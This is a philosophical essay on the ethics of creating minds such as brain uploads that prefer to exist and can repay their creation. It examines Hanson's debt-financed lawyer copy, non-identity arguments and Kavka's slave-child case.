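# Is it morally unproblematic to create minds that prefer to exist and can pay for their existence?

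## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies acts which determine who will exist. Its standard examples are parents having children and governments adopting policies that change which people will be alive centuries from now. The same problems arise for minds that might be made to order, such as uploads, which are working software copies of particular human brains. One short answer is that creating a mind is morally unproblematic if the mind would prefer to exist and can pay for its existence. On this view, creating it wrongs nobody and needs no further defence.

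The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a rule very close to this. *Hanson* (2010), a blog post that quotes him at length, describes competing factories that can build many kinds of creature to precise designs and give each whatever debts or rights the factories prefer. Hanson's principle is that a creature should exist if it wants to exist, meaning that it would want to if it existed, and "can pay for itself". The factory bears the initial cost, and Hanson lists seven ways the creature could repay it: slavery, debt, stock, contract, gratitude, shared goals and reproduction. Any of these meets the payment condition, so a creature that works off its cost as a slave satisfies it as fully as one that repays a loan. Hanson expects competition to leave most such creatures with little beyond what they cost. When libertarians tell him that nobody should be born in debt, he fears that they are only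 assuming present customs are best.

The payment condition could become the main limit on how many software minds exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that exact copying is quick and easy wherever hardware is available. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it.

### An argument with three premises

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the claim runs as follows.

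1. The created mind has no complaint, because it prefers to exist.
2. Other people have no complaint, because the mind pays for its existence.
3. Nobody else could have a complaint, and once nobody has one, no other objection remains.

Hence creating the mind is morally unproblematic.

The last premise includes the idea that an act can be wrong only if it gives some particular individual grounds to object. Philosophers call such positions person-affecting views. Pummer (2024) defends one in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, and his guiding question is whether something could be said against the act from any particular person's self-interested point of view. Someone can grant the premises about preference and payment and still reject the conclusion if they think that slavery is wrong even when the slave does not mind, or that a crowded and poor world is worse than a smaller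 and richer one whoever lives in it.

Seven cases from the literature test the premises, and most of them concern the claim that the mind has no complaint. In one, an uploaded lawyer agrees to be copied on borrowed money, which raises the question of whether one person's agreement can stand in for another's. In another, gold is dropped on people whom nobody could ask. This case tests the appeal to hypothetical consent, the consent a being would supposedly give if somebody could ask it. The case of a person who is glad to have been born tests whether gladness cancels a complaint. The case of a pill that creates a wish and then satisfies it tests whether satisfying a preference is worth anything when someone created the preference in order to satisfy it. Antifrustrationists hold that this is no better than having no preference.

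The payment premise is hardest to defend for a population of copies living on the lowest wage they accept, because their competition can cost other workers more than the copies' payments cover. The other two cases mainly test the premise that no other objection remains. In one, a couple takes money to conceive a child who will be a slave. In the other, a designer builds a mind that wants to serve. In both, the created being may have no complaint, but many people still think someone has acted badly.

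### What "prefers to exist" can mean

The phrase "prefer to exist" covers three attitudes. A being may want to go on living. It may look back and approve of having been created (ex-post ratification). Or there may be a preference, before it exists, that it come to exist (an ex-ante preference).

A person can want to go on living without approving of having been created, and the reverse, though the two often go together. An old man in great pain may be glad to have lived but want to die this week. A woman may want to go on living because she dreads death or has children to raise, yet think it would have been better if she had never been born. Each "wants to exist" in one sense but not the other, and Hanson's bracketed gloss does not settle which sense he needs. Wanting to continue a life is also different from having a life worth living, one that is on balance good for its owner, and is poor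 evidence of it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argues that once minds can copy themselves cheaply, selection will favour those that value life "even when life is hard or short". The resulting population would consist largely of minds that want to continue, whatever their lives were like.

An ex-ante preference, one held before the mind is created, cannot belong to that mind, because a preference is somebody's state and the mind does not yet exist. *Better to be than not to be?* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2012) makes the parallel point that having a level of well-being, even zero, is a property and so needs a bearer. When defenders of the claim say that a mind "would prefer" to exist, they mean that it will prefer this if it is made. That may be true, and the maker may know it, but the preference would come after the act of creation, and nobody has given permission for that act.

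Three things can stand in for the preference that a mind lacks before it exists. The simplest is a prediction by the maker, who expects the mind to approve of its creation and acts on that expectation. Such a prediction can be well founded, but a maker who designs the mind may also design its approval, in which case the prediction comes true because the maker arranged it.

Another substitute is a guardian who judges on the mind's behalf. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a guardian angel who cares only about her charge. One outcome is better for a person than another if and only if the angel would choose it for that person's sake. Since the angel exists before her charge does, she can prefer in advance that the charge not be brought into a life of negative welfare, and that the charge be brought into a life of positive welfare ("Or so it may seem, at least," they add). They acknowledge a problem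 with the phrase "for that person's sake". If it means "in view of what is better for her", the account is circular. If it has some independent meaning, the angel might choose things that are not good for her charge. For example, perhaps one ought to want a friend, for the friend's own sake, to feel sorrow at the suffering of others, but it is not obvious that the sorrow is good for the friend. They suspect that the circular version may be the better one, and think it could still be informative. More important for the claim, the angel judges by the being's interests, meaning what is good or bad for it, and her verdict can differ from the being's own later verdict.

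The last substitute is available only for copies. The person to be copied already exists, can be asked, and knows much about what the copy will be like from her own experience. Hanson's lawyer agrees if she judges that her copy would find life "worth living". She has a real preference before the copy is made, but it is her preference rather than the copy's, and the copy will owe the money.

### Whether existence can be better for someone

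A mind that endorses its creation seems to be saying that existing is better for it than never having existed. Several philosophers deny that this could ever be true. In 1967 Jan Narveson argued that nobody's happiness increases when a happy child is born, because the child did not exist before and so is not happier than he used to be. Freud had made a similar complaint about an old joke, which says that it is best never to have been born, but that hardly one person in a hundred thousand is so lucky.

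John Broome gave the objection its standard form, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote in full. It is a reduction to absurdity.

1. Suppose that, for some person, living is better than never living.
2. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".
4. So it would not have been worse for her, and the supposition is false.

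The same steps, with "better" and "worse" exchanged, prove that existence can never be worse for anyone either. A defender of the claim could therefore use Broome's argument to show that creation harms nobody, but she would also have to accept that it benefits nobody. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe two possible futures with equal numbers of different people, one in which all of them have excellent lives and one in which all have hellish lives, while those alive now fare the same in both. If existence is neither better nor worse for anyone, and an outcome can be better only by being better for somebody, then the blissful future is no better than the hellish one, which almost nobody can accept.

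Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object to Broome's step from what *is* worse for a person to what *would have been* worse for her. "Better for" relates three things: a state in which the person lives, a state in which she never does, and the person herself. The two states are abstract and exist whether or not they come about, but the person is concrete, and the relation can hold only if she exists. Suppose she does, and has a life worth living. Then living is better for her than never living, so never living *is* worse for her than living. It does not follow that it *would have been* worse for her had she never lived, because she would not have existed to stand in the relation. Broome's argument needs an extra principle: A is better for someone than B only if B would be worse for her than A, were B to come about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this principle where the person exists in both outcomes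 and reject it where she exists in only one.

They admit that this has a drawback. If someone says that exercise keeps him fit, he implies something about what would happen if he stopped, and the philosopher Johan Brännmark objected to them that denying a similar implication for "better for" is a serious step. Their best evidence that "better for" need not carry this implication comes from preference. A living woman can prefer her life to never having lived, even though, if she had never lived, she would not have dispreferred that state or any other. Ratification is an attitude of this kind. So even if they are wrong about "better for", Broome's argument does not make it incoherent to be glad that one exists.

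Their reply makes the comparison depend on which state of affairs is actual. Li illustrates this in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*. Abed has a welfare of 100 whatever happens, while Bing either never exists, exists at 100, or exists at −100. Suppose that only the good of actual people counts in ranking outcomes, and that existence can be better or worse for those who actually exist. If nobody creates Bing, all three outcomes are equally good, since Abed fares the same in each. If somebody creates her at 100, the outcome is better than one without her; if somebody creates her at −100, it is worse. On this combination of views, a maker who creates a happy Bing improves matters, but a maker who doesn't create her has not failed to bring about a better outcome, because creating her counts as better only if she actually exists.

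Other philosophers defend a stronger claim. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, argue that a good life can be better for a potential person than never existing, and that the situation in which he never exists can be worse for him. Ingmar Persson argues in *Inclusive Ethics* that never existing is worse for merely possible persons than a good life would be. Bykvist and a co-author, in *Persson's merely possible persons*, judge his argument invalid as stated and still doubtful once repaired. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that the metaphysical objection to such comparisons proves too much, since it would imply that no world is better than any other for anybody. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends the comparison for persons who exist, and attributes the resistance to an ambiguity that appears when two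 alternatives carry different standards of comparison, or when one of them carries none.

Broome's inference does seem to need the extra principle, and nobody is forced to grant it. What ratification can establish depends on whether one does. If Broome is right, a mind that approves of its creation may still judge correctly that its life is good, but not that it is better off than it would have been. Derek Parfit held in 1984 that causing someone to exist can be good for that person without being better for him than the alternative. The mind's approval may then show that it has no complaint, but not that the maker left it better off. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, the mind can correctly judge that existing is better for it than never existing. But that comparison is true because of the mind's interests, as its guardian would weigh them, and the mind's approval is only evidence about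 those interests and could be mistaken. On either view, the approval does not apply retroactively to the time before the creation, when the maker had to decide. Only the stronger position of Persson, or of Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, would allow one to say that a good life left uncreated was a loss to the one who might have lived it.

### Permissible, good and required

"Unproblematic" means something different from Hanson's "should exist". An act is permissible if it is not wrong, and required if it would be wrong not to do it. Whether its outcome is good, or better than the alternatives, is a separate question. Pummer, for example, holds that even if beaming happy people onto a distant empty planet made the world better, nobody would be under any moral pressure to do it. An outcome can also be good without making anyone better off. *It's Good To Create Happy People* suggests that if being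 better off requires an earlier or alternative state of the same person, creating someone with a good life can still be good in this way. A reader persuaded by Broome can therefore still call such a creation good.

The difference between permitting and requiring underlies the procreation asymmetry, the view that expected misery is a reason against creating someone while expected happiness is no reason for it. Narveson's slogan, as Li quotes it, is that ethics is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Pummer illustrates the asymmetry with two buttons. One creates Eve, who will have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, and the other creates Zeke, who will have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. Creating Zeke is clearly wrong, but not creating Eve seems perfectly all right.

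One explanation appeals to complaints. If someone creates Zeke, he exists and has a complaint about being created. If nobody creates Eve, there is no Eve to complain, and Pummer repeats another philosopher's remark that there can be no "ghostly" complaints. A critic may reply that this explanation assumes another asymmetry, since it counts complaints towards wrongness but doesn't count the gratitude Eve would have felt. Pummer grants that the view is asymmetric, but answers that many people find it a compelling way to think about wrongness. A more practical explanation is that raising children is burdensome, so a duty to create every happy child would be too demanding. Li sets this explanation aside as true only by accident, since helping people who already exist can be just as burdensome. If factories created minds and recovered their costs, the burden might disappear.

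Total utilitarians, who hold that one must always maximise the sum of welfare, reject the asymmetry. Pummer objects that their view would require people alive today to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future held 10⁴⁰ happy people rather than 10²⁰.

The asymmetry is compatible with the claim that creation is unproblematic, but it rules out Hanson's "should" if he means that the prospects of a creature who would be happy and able to pay its way are themselves a reason to create it. The asymmetry also makes risk a problem. Almost every life includes some suffering, and no maker can be certain how a new mind will fare. If expected misery counts against creating a mind and expected happiness counts for nothing, almost every act of creation is wrong.

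Pummer's solution is that the happiness in a life can make creating it permissible without making it required. Suppose you can save a stranger from a falling boulder only by losing your legs. You may save the stranger, but you may also refuse, because the threat to your legs is a permitting reason. Getting your shoes muddy would not be enough to justify refusing. Now suppose Amy will have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her life is well worth living, and she has no overall complaint about being created. But she does have a partial complaint, because the six months of suffering count against creating her from her own point of view. Pummer concludes that there is a moral reason against creating Amy, but that her happiness can make creating her permissible, just as the danger to your legs makes it permissible not to save the stranger.

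A mind like Amy may prefer to exist, in every sense open to it, and still have that partial complaint. If Pummer is right, creating her can be permissible, but it needs a defence, and her maker has to be able to point to the happiness in her life as that defence.

### What makes a life go well

How much we can conclude from a mind's preference for existing depends on what makes a life good for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. On the preference view, which Li and others call the desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's preferences are satisfied. Objective-list theorists name certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and perhaps freedom, that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. Hybrid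 views count satisfied desires as one good among several.

The claim fits best with the preference view, on which a mind's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. But existing is only one of the things a mind may want, and it may want to exist while most of its other wants go unfulfilled. For a hedonist, a mind's preference to exist is some evidence about its pleasures and pains, but the evidence is weaker if its maker chose the preference. On an objective-list view, a mind could prefer to exist, pay all its debts, get everything it wants, and still have a poor life because it has no friends or freedom, even though it doesn't miss them.

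## An uploaded lawyer agrees to be copied on borrowed money

The claim looks most plausible in a case from Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads. An upload who works as a contract lawyer is neutral about whether there should be more people like her, and someone offers to pay to copy her. The original will keep everything that only one of them can have, such as a painting, a spouse or her present job, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she decides the copy would consider its life "worth living".

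The lawyer does not want company and gets nothing for agreeing, so she has only the copy's welfare to consider. If she were taking a fee, as the couple who conceive a slave child do, she would have a motive to judge the copy's prospects generously.

In Hanson's example, the original might consider her copy's life worth living if the copy's wage as a contract lawyer, plus interest on whatever wealth the copy starts with, covers some minimum standard of living. He then lets that starting wealth be negative. Somebody lends the copy the price of her new brain and body, and she pays the loan back from her earnings. If the wage is high enough, her life may still be worth living, even though she begins it in debt.

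### The wage at which the copy is worth making

Hanson gives no figures, so suppose that the hardware costs 500, that the lender charges 10% a year, and that the lawyer would accept a living of 30 a year but nothing less. Interest on the loan comes to 50 a year. The copy therefore needs

wage ≥ minimum living + interest rate × loan = 30 + 0.10 × 500 = 80.

By the lawyer's own test, the copy is worth making if her wage is above 80. If someone gave the copy her hardware, she would need only 30. If someone also gave her 200 in savings, the interest would cover 20 of that, and she would need a wage of only 10.

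A wage of 80 covers the copy's living costs and the interest but none of the principal, so she would owe 500 for as long as she lived. If the lender wanted the loan repaid over twenty years, she would have to pay nearly 59 a year, and the threshold wage would rise to about 89. At a wage of 100, she could live on 30, pay the lender 70, and clear the debt in a little over thirteen years.

Hanson next drops the assumption that the original is neutral about having a copy. She may like the company or dislike the extra competition for work, and either feeling changes the income at which she would agree, which makes that threshold harder to interpret. A lonely lawyer might agree at 75, which would leave her copy 5 short of an acceptable living. The threshold would then measure what the copy's life is worth to both of them together, although only the copy would bear the shortfall.

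### A wage that falls after the copy exists

Suppose the lawyer agrees when the wage is 100, and soon afterwards the wage falls to 70 and stays there. In this case the fall is just bad luck. A later case deals with wages that fall because there are so many copies.

The copy owes 50 of her 70 in interest, which leaves her 20, or 10 less than the least the lawyer would accept. If she insists on living on 30, she can pay only 40, and the lender adds the missing 10 to her debt, where it also accrues interest. After ten years she has paid 400 and owes about 659. Only the debt pushes her below her minimum, since the original does the same work for the same reduced wage and, with no loan, still has 40 to spare.

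The claim that a mind "can pay for its existence" is a forecast about wages, interest rates, and the mind's health and willingness to work, so its maker cannot verify it before switching the mind on. The lawyer must predict both her copy's solvency and its approval of being created before the copy exists. Even with excellent evidence, she may turn out to be wrong about either, and by then nobody can undo the creation.

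The payment condition therefore has two readings. If "can pay" means that the mind will in fact pay, no maker knows when she creates a mind whether the claim covers it. If it means that one can reasonably expect the mind to pay, the claim covers some creations that turn out badly. Suppose the lawyer sees an 80% chance of a lasting wage of 100 and a 20% chance of a lasting wage of 70. The average is 94, which is above 80, so she would agree. Many lawyers could reason this way without making a mistake, and about a fifth of their copies would live on 20 a year or sink deeper into debt.

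A copy's solvency also doesn't determine whether she is glad to exist. A copy living on 20 may be glad after all, because the lawyer misjudged how little she could be happy on. A copy who earns 100 and never misses a payment may wish that nobody had made her, because the person she remembers marrying is at home with the original.

### Whether the lawyer chose for herself

Before the copy exists, only the lawyer's preference is available. How much that preference can justify seems to depend on whether the lawyer and the copy are the same person. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom note in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person copied.

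Derek Parfit gave the best-known treatment of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, where each half is enough to carry his memories and character. Two people wake up, each sure that he is Parfit. They cannot both be him, since they are two people and he was one, and nothing favours either over the other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, Parfit would have survived with it, and it would be odd if he died because the other half survived too. He concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, rather than identity, and that a person can have this continuity with two later people at once.

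Suppose the copy continues the lawyer in whatever way matters. The lawyer has then borrowed against her own future, as a student does to pay for law school, and the copy will remember deciding to do it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects that uploads who can veto copies will feel a stronger ownership of their existence. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of emulating brains, thinks matters would be easier if emulation preserved identity, because people could then sign contracts in advance to protect their emulated lives.

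But the original continues the lawyer too, at least as well as the copy does. If a debtor split in two, her bank would expect to collect from both halves. Continuity gives no reason why one of them should owe 500 and the other nothing. If they shared the debt, each would pay 25 a year and need a wage of 55, and after wages fell to 70 each would have 45 to live on. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that closely related instances of one mind might share rights and responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago. Hanson also mentions loans to a whole family of copies. So anyone who defends the contract by saying that the lawyer chose for herself has trouble explaining why the original owes nothing.

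The lawyer might answer that people may arrange their own futures as they please, and that many work hard at thirty to rest at sixty. But the person who rests at sixty is the one who did the work. The copy will never get back the spouse or the painting, and the original's comfort does not compensate her for the debt. Parfit also discussed a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and concluded that it is wrong to treat one's future self in ways that would be wrong towards somebody else. On that view, a reckless loan would be open to moral criticism even if the copy is the lawyer.

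If the copy is a new person, then one person signed a debt for another. Knowing somebody extremely well does not normally entitle you to borrow in her name. Chomanski's main argument assumes that the copy is a new person, and he contrasts emulations with airline passengers, who also put their lives in other people's hands but choose to board. The lawyer's preference can still count as the judgement of a guardian who knows her charge better than any parent does. That judgement may be a good reason to make the copy, but the analogy with guardians does not settle whether it can also bind the copy to repay 500.

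The philosopher David Lewis offered a third description of such cases in his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity". He argued that when one person seems to divide into two, there were two people all along, who shared one body and one set of thoughts until they separated. If he is right, the copy also signed the contract. She would have had a preference about what happened to her, and both women would have accepted the risk of being the one left with the debt. This makes the contract look much fairer. But Lewis's view also has the strange result that the number of people who signed depends on whether a technician later makes the copy, and few people will want a contract's validity to depend on that.

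A cautious lawyer can decide without settling whether the copy would be her or a new person. She can agree only to terms she would accept if she expected to wake up as the copy. That would stop her from treating the loan as someone else's problem, but if the copy is a new person, it still would not have agreed to the loan.

### The lawyer compared with a parent

Hanson compares copying with having a child. An upload, like a parent, would think about what the newcomer costs, how well it could live, and how much she wants another entity like herself. Unlike a parent, whose newborn has no views about careers or debt, the uploaded lawyer knows exactly what her copy will value when it is made, because the values are her own. She also knows that the copy can practise law, since copies need no raising or training.

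Her advantage shrinks from then on. Hanson notes that the two minds diverge as their experiences differ, and values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He suggests that copies in a very large family might try harder to be different. Anyone might change after waking up, as the lawyer's copy does, without her spouse or job and with a debt of 500, which is five years' pay even at a wage of 100.

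Such a change can make the forecast wrong even if the wage stays the same. The lawyer's minimum was 30, but suppose the copy comes to think, after some years, that a life on less than 45 is not worth the trouble. Her threshold rises to 95. At a wage of 90 she pays her interest on time and has 40 left, so the lender has no complaint, but she no longer approves of the bargain. If she later gets used to living on 20, she will approve again even though her circumstances have not improved.

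The first lawyer to agree has no older copies to watch, so the lives of later copies would be easier to predict. In *The Age of Em*, uploads get a good idea of what their own lives will be like by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs.

Parents usually provide for their children without charging them, and many people think they have a duty to provide. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* extends that duty to the makers of minds, saying they must make fair provision for their progeny. A debt of 500 hardly seems like provision of any kind, though a defender could say that the job prospects are the provision and the debt is its price.

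In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They say societies would surely restrict this, and might require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. They think similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves. In the lawyer's case, a bond of 100 invested at the same 10% would yield 10 a year, which is what the copy lacks when her wage falls to 70. Insuring her against earning nothing would take a bond of 800. A bond puts the risk of a bad forecast on the people who decided to make the copy, whereas Hanson's loan puts most of it on the copy, who had no part in the decision if she is a new person.

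### One copy, with nobody else affected

The claim should be strongest when everything goes well. Suppose the wage stays at 100, and there is so much legal work that one more lawyer doesn't change anyone's pay. The lender gets his 10%, and the original loses nothing she cares about. After a year, the copy is asked about her life and says she is glad to exist and intends to go on.

The lawyer doesn't seem to have wronged anyone by agreeing to this. One of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions is that minds able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it, and the lawyer had better grounds than most makers for expecting approval. People who think every act of creation needs a justification can point to the good life that followed. So the claim seems about right for the *making* of a single copy, when the forecast is sound and nobody else is affected.

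The debt needs its own argument. The copy could consistently say that she is glad the lawyer agreed and that she does not see why she owes anybody 500. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that you may not give me a book and then seize money from me to pay for it, even if I have nothing better to spend the money on. The lender can reply that I can hand back the book, whereas the copy uses his hardware every second and would hardly want to return it. But she cannot return it without ceasing to run, so keeping it is poor evidence that she accepts the price.

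The lender's better reply is that without the loan he would not have paid for the hardware, and there would have been no copy to object. If nobody would have made her on any other terms, she cannot say that a fairer contract would have left her better off. But the original might have agreed to pay half, or the lender might have settled for 8%, and the same copy, with the same memories, could then have started life owing less. She has an ordinary complaint about any part of the debt that somebody added because she was not there to bargain.

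### A right to refuse or discharge the debt

The fate of a copy who cannot pay depends on what the lender is allowed to do. Hanson imagines copies that run out of money and must be "evicted" from their brains and bodies. Many people would see this as death. Others, he suggests, might see it as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since "they" would lose only their experiences since the last copy event. He expects selection to favour people who take this more relaxed view.

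How much eviction harms the copy depends on the dispute about identity. If she survives as the original in the way she cares about, eviction after an afternoon may deprive her of only that afternoon, but eviction after ten years destroys ten years of memories and friendships that the original never had. If the copy is a new person, eviction kills her in either case.

One remedy would be to ask the copy as soon as she wakes. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give it. The copy certainly can, and she will probably agree because she has the lawyer's values. Asking her would still be a test, because she now knows which of the two women has to pay. But her answer means little if the alternative is eviction. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that uploads will usually have a right to suicide, which spares a copy from being forced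 to live. If she declines to use that right, she shows that she prefers life in debt to death, but this doesn't show that she agrees to the debt.

She could refuse the loan freely only if she could refuse it and go on living. Bankruptcy law gives ordinary debtors something close to this, and the figures above allow an estimate of what it would cost. Suppose the odds are still four in five for a lasting wage of 100 and one in five for 70, and the lender cares only about receiving 50 a year on average. He could enforce the loan whatever the wage. He could let the copy reduce her payments to 40 if the wage settles at 70, and charge a little more if it settles at 100. Or he could take about 78% of whatever she earns above 30. The last arrangement resembles Hanson's suggestion, in a footnote, that the loan might work more like a joint investment.

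| Terms | Copy pays at 100 | Copy keeps at 100 | Copy pays at 70 | Copy keeps at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan enforced in full | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 20.00 |
| Loan with a write-down | 52.50 | 47.50 | 40.00 | 30.00 |
| Share of wages above 30 | 54.69 | 45.31 | 31.25 | 38.75 |

The write-down costs 2.50 a year when things go well and keeps the copy at her minimum when they go badly. This seems cheap, and a lawyer acting in the copy's interests would surely insist on it. In practice it would cost somewhat more, because some copies would work less or default on purpose. Hanson proposes that lenders discourage deliberate default by refusing loans to any upload whose family includes a defaulter. That would protect lenders, but it would also make other copies suffer for one copy's default.

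Without some such right, the indebted copy's position can be very close to slavery. If she earns 80, someone who spent 500 on hardware and owned her outright would spend 30 on her upkeep and keep 50. The lender also gets 50 and leaves her 30. If she earns 70, a lender who insists on full payment leaves her 20, which is less than the 30 an owner would spend on her upkeep. A free copy is better off than a slave because she can keep a rise in pay, change employers and eventually clear the debt, but at a wage of 80 or below, the debt removes most of the value of those freedoms.

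She also cannot rely on the self-interest of whoever controls the hardware. A post at Econlib (2016) on slavery in Hanson's scenario argues that, law and morality aside, employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that they do not know how much each worker can do. Copying removes that reason, because an employer can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, see what they achieve, and use the results against all the rest. Hanson replies, in effect, that slavery would hardly be worth the trouble, because low wages remove most of the profit. That may make slavery less common, but it does not protect a copy whose work is valuable.

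Chomanski proposes that emulated minds protect themselves through competition, by spending some of their income on rival protection agencies or choosing which state to be citizens of, so that they don't depend on any single firm or government. He starts from an account in which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs in order to flourish, he is the only one who can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. Having more suppliers makes her less vulnerable. This would help the lawyer's copy, because a right to refuse the lender's terms does her little good if he owns the only hardware she can run on. But protection at 5 a year would raise her threshold to 85, and she would need it most after her wage had fallen, when it would be hardest to afford.

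As a simpler safeguard, the original could co-sign the loan. If the wage falls to 70, she has 40 a year more than she needs, and 10 of that would bring the copy back to the minimum. A lawyer who trusts her forecast expects to lose little by signing. If she refuses, the copy may fairly ask why she was willing to take the risk only when someone else would bear the loss.

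## A couple is paid to conceive a child who will be a slave

The lawyer's copy starts life in debt, and if her wage is low enough, her position is close to slavery. In an older case, the new person is a slave from birth. Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, imagined a couple who do not plan to have children. A slaveholder offers them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth. They want a yacht, so they sign a contract they cannot get out of and conceive a boy. He suffers as a slave, but his life is worth living. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells the story and adds that the boy himself would say his life is worth living, and that he doesn't wish he had never been born.

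The boy seems to meet both conditions of the claim. He approves of having been created, and the slaveholder, who presumably expects to recover the money from the boy's work, has more than paid for his creation. Slavery comes first on Hanson's list of ways a creature could repay its maker. Yet Kavka calls the couple's conduct "outrageous", and most people who hear the story agree. A defender of the claim must either say that the couple did nothing wrong in creating the boy or explain why it was wrong even though he is glad to exist and his creation has been paid for.

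### Why the boy is no worse off

The obvious explanation, that the couple harmed the boy, fails because of the non-identity problem. We can set out the argument for this case in steps, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

1. An act harms someone only if it leaves him worse off than he would have been if the agent had done something else.
2. The couple had two alternatives. They could have refused the contract and had no child, or refused it and had a child anyway.
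3. If they had had no child, the boy would never have existed.
4. If they had had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived it at a different moment, from a different sperm and perhaps a different egg. That child would have been somebody else.
5. So the boy had no better life available to him, and since his life is worth living, it is not worse for him than never existing.
6. Therefore the couple did not harm him.
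7. An act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. The couple and the slaveholder got what they wanted, and we can suppose that the contract affected nobody else.
8. Therefore the couple did nothing wrong.

Kavka spoke of the "precariousness" of existence, meaning that each of us would not exist if our parents had acted slightly differently. The fifth step holds whether or not existence can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, the boy has gained, and if the comparison makes no sense, he has neither gained nor lost. In either case, the couple have not left him worse off. The seventh step is a person-affecting principle of the kind the claim itself relies on.

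In many non-identity cases, the parents would otherwise have had a different and happier child. Parfit discusses a girl who has a baby at fourteen, when she could have waited and given a later baby a better start. Several proposed solutions use that comparison. According to one, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. Another compares the lives of different people who could fit the same description, such as "the child produced by the couple", and treats the contract as making things worse for whoever fits it. Neither provides an objection to the contract, because without the $50,000 the couple would have had no child. A total utilitarian has even less to object to, since the contract adds a life worth living and also benefits the couple, who get a yacht.

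The objection to creating the boy does not seem to depend on harm to anybody else, though one could argue that others do suffer. In *Wrongful Life*, McMahan (1997) describes two genetic engineers who want a child with a moderately severe cognitive disability, perhaps because such a child would never want to live independently of them. They alter a sperm and produce one. The child's life is worth living, and a different child would have existed if they had conceived normally. The parents have exactly what they wanted, so nobody is worse off, but McMahan thinks most of us would strongly object to what they did. Like the couple the slaveholder paid, they created a child to suit themselves, and the child bears the consequences.

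### The conception and the handover

Kazez points out that the couple did many wrong things, including selling a child, and that the puzzle concerns only the child's creation. The non-identity argument covers fewer of the events than it may seem to, so it helps to take them in order.

Once the boy is born, the couple could make him better off by keeping him or finding him a decent home, and the slaveholder could do so by freeing him on any day of his life. Handing him over and holding him as a slave therefore both harm him by the ordinary test in the first step. Even if the boy exists only because the slaveholder expected to own him, that doesn't give the slaveholder a right to keep him. Similarly, if two farmers had a daughter only because they expected her to work on the farm, they would still have no right to keep her there when she is thirty and wants to leave.

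The couple might reply that they had no choice by the time of the birth, because the contract was enforceable and officers would have taken the baby anyway. If so, their last free decision was to conceive a child under those terms. A man who sells a burglar the key to somebody's house cannot excuse himself by saying that he no longer had it on the night of the burglary. But the householder would have been better off if the man had refused to sell, whereas the boy would not have been better off if the couple had refused to conceive. The question remains whether people can wrong someone by arranging for others to wrong him later, when he would not exist without the arrangement.

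Suppose the slaveholder dies a week before the birth and his heirs cancel the contract. The boy grows up free, in a good home, and learns at twenty why his parents conceived him. Nobody has enslaved him, so any complaint he has about his creation must be about what the couple intended or risked. Philosophers' explanations of the original case have different implications for this one, so it is a useful test of them.

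### Exploitation and restricted lives

Kazez sets three further conditions for an explanation. It should not require couples to have the best-off child they could, and it should not oblige anyone to have children. It should also imply that the couple paid by the slaveholder acts wrongly but that enslaved Americans who had children before abolition did not, although they too knew their children would be slaves. This last condition is hard to meet, and in the discussion under her post Kazez begins to wonder whether to insist on it.

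Kavka's main explanation extends Kant's rule against treating rational beings merely as means to our ends, so that it also covers creating them. The couple exploit their power to create people by using it only to get a yacht. The explanation fits what most people find repellent about the couple, and it doesn't imply that the enslaved parents did wrong, since they are not making money out of anybody. It also explains why the boy's approval does not excuse the couple, since people can gain from being exploited. An employer who pays a desperate worker almost nothing may leave her better off than she would be without the job, but he is still taking advantage of her. Liberto (2014) develops a related view, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns whether existing people have treated future people unfairly. On this account, the boy whose slaveholder died also has a complaint,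 since his parents made him for the money.

To see whether exploitation is the whole explanation, Kazez changes the story so that nobody uses the child. Everyone born in one state becomes a slave at eighteen, and everyone born in another is free. A couple from the free state, visiting the slave state without contraception, want a baby and conceive one there, reasoning that its life will be worth living even in slavery. They have ordinary motives and make no profit, yet Kazez thinks they have still done something wrong. I would not put too much weight on this case, because the travellers could have waited a few weeks and had a free child at home, whereas the yacht buyers had no other child in prospect. Some of our disapproval of the travellers may come from comparing their child with the free one they could have had.

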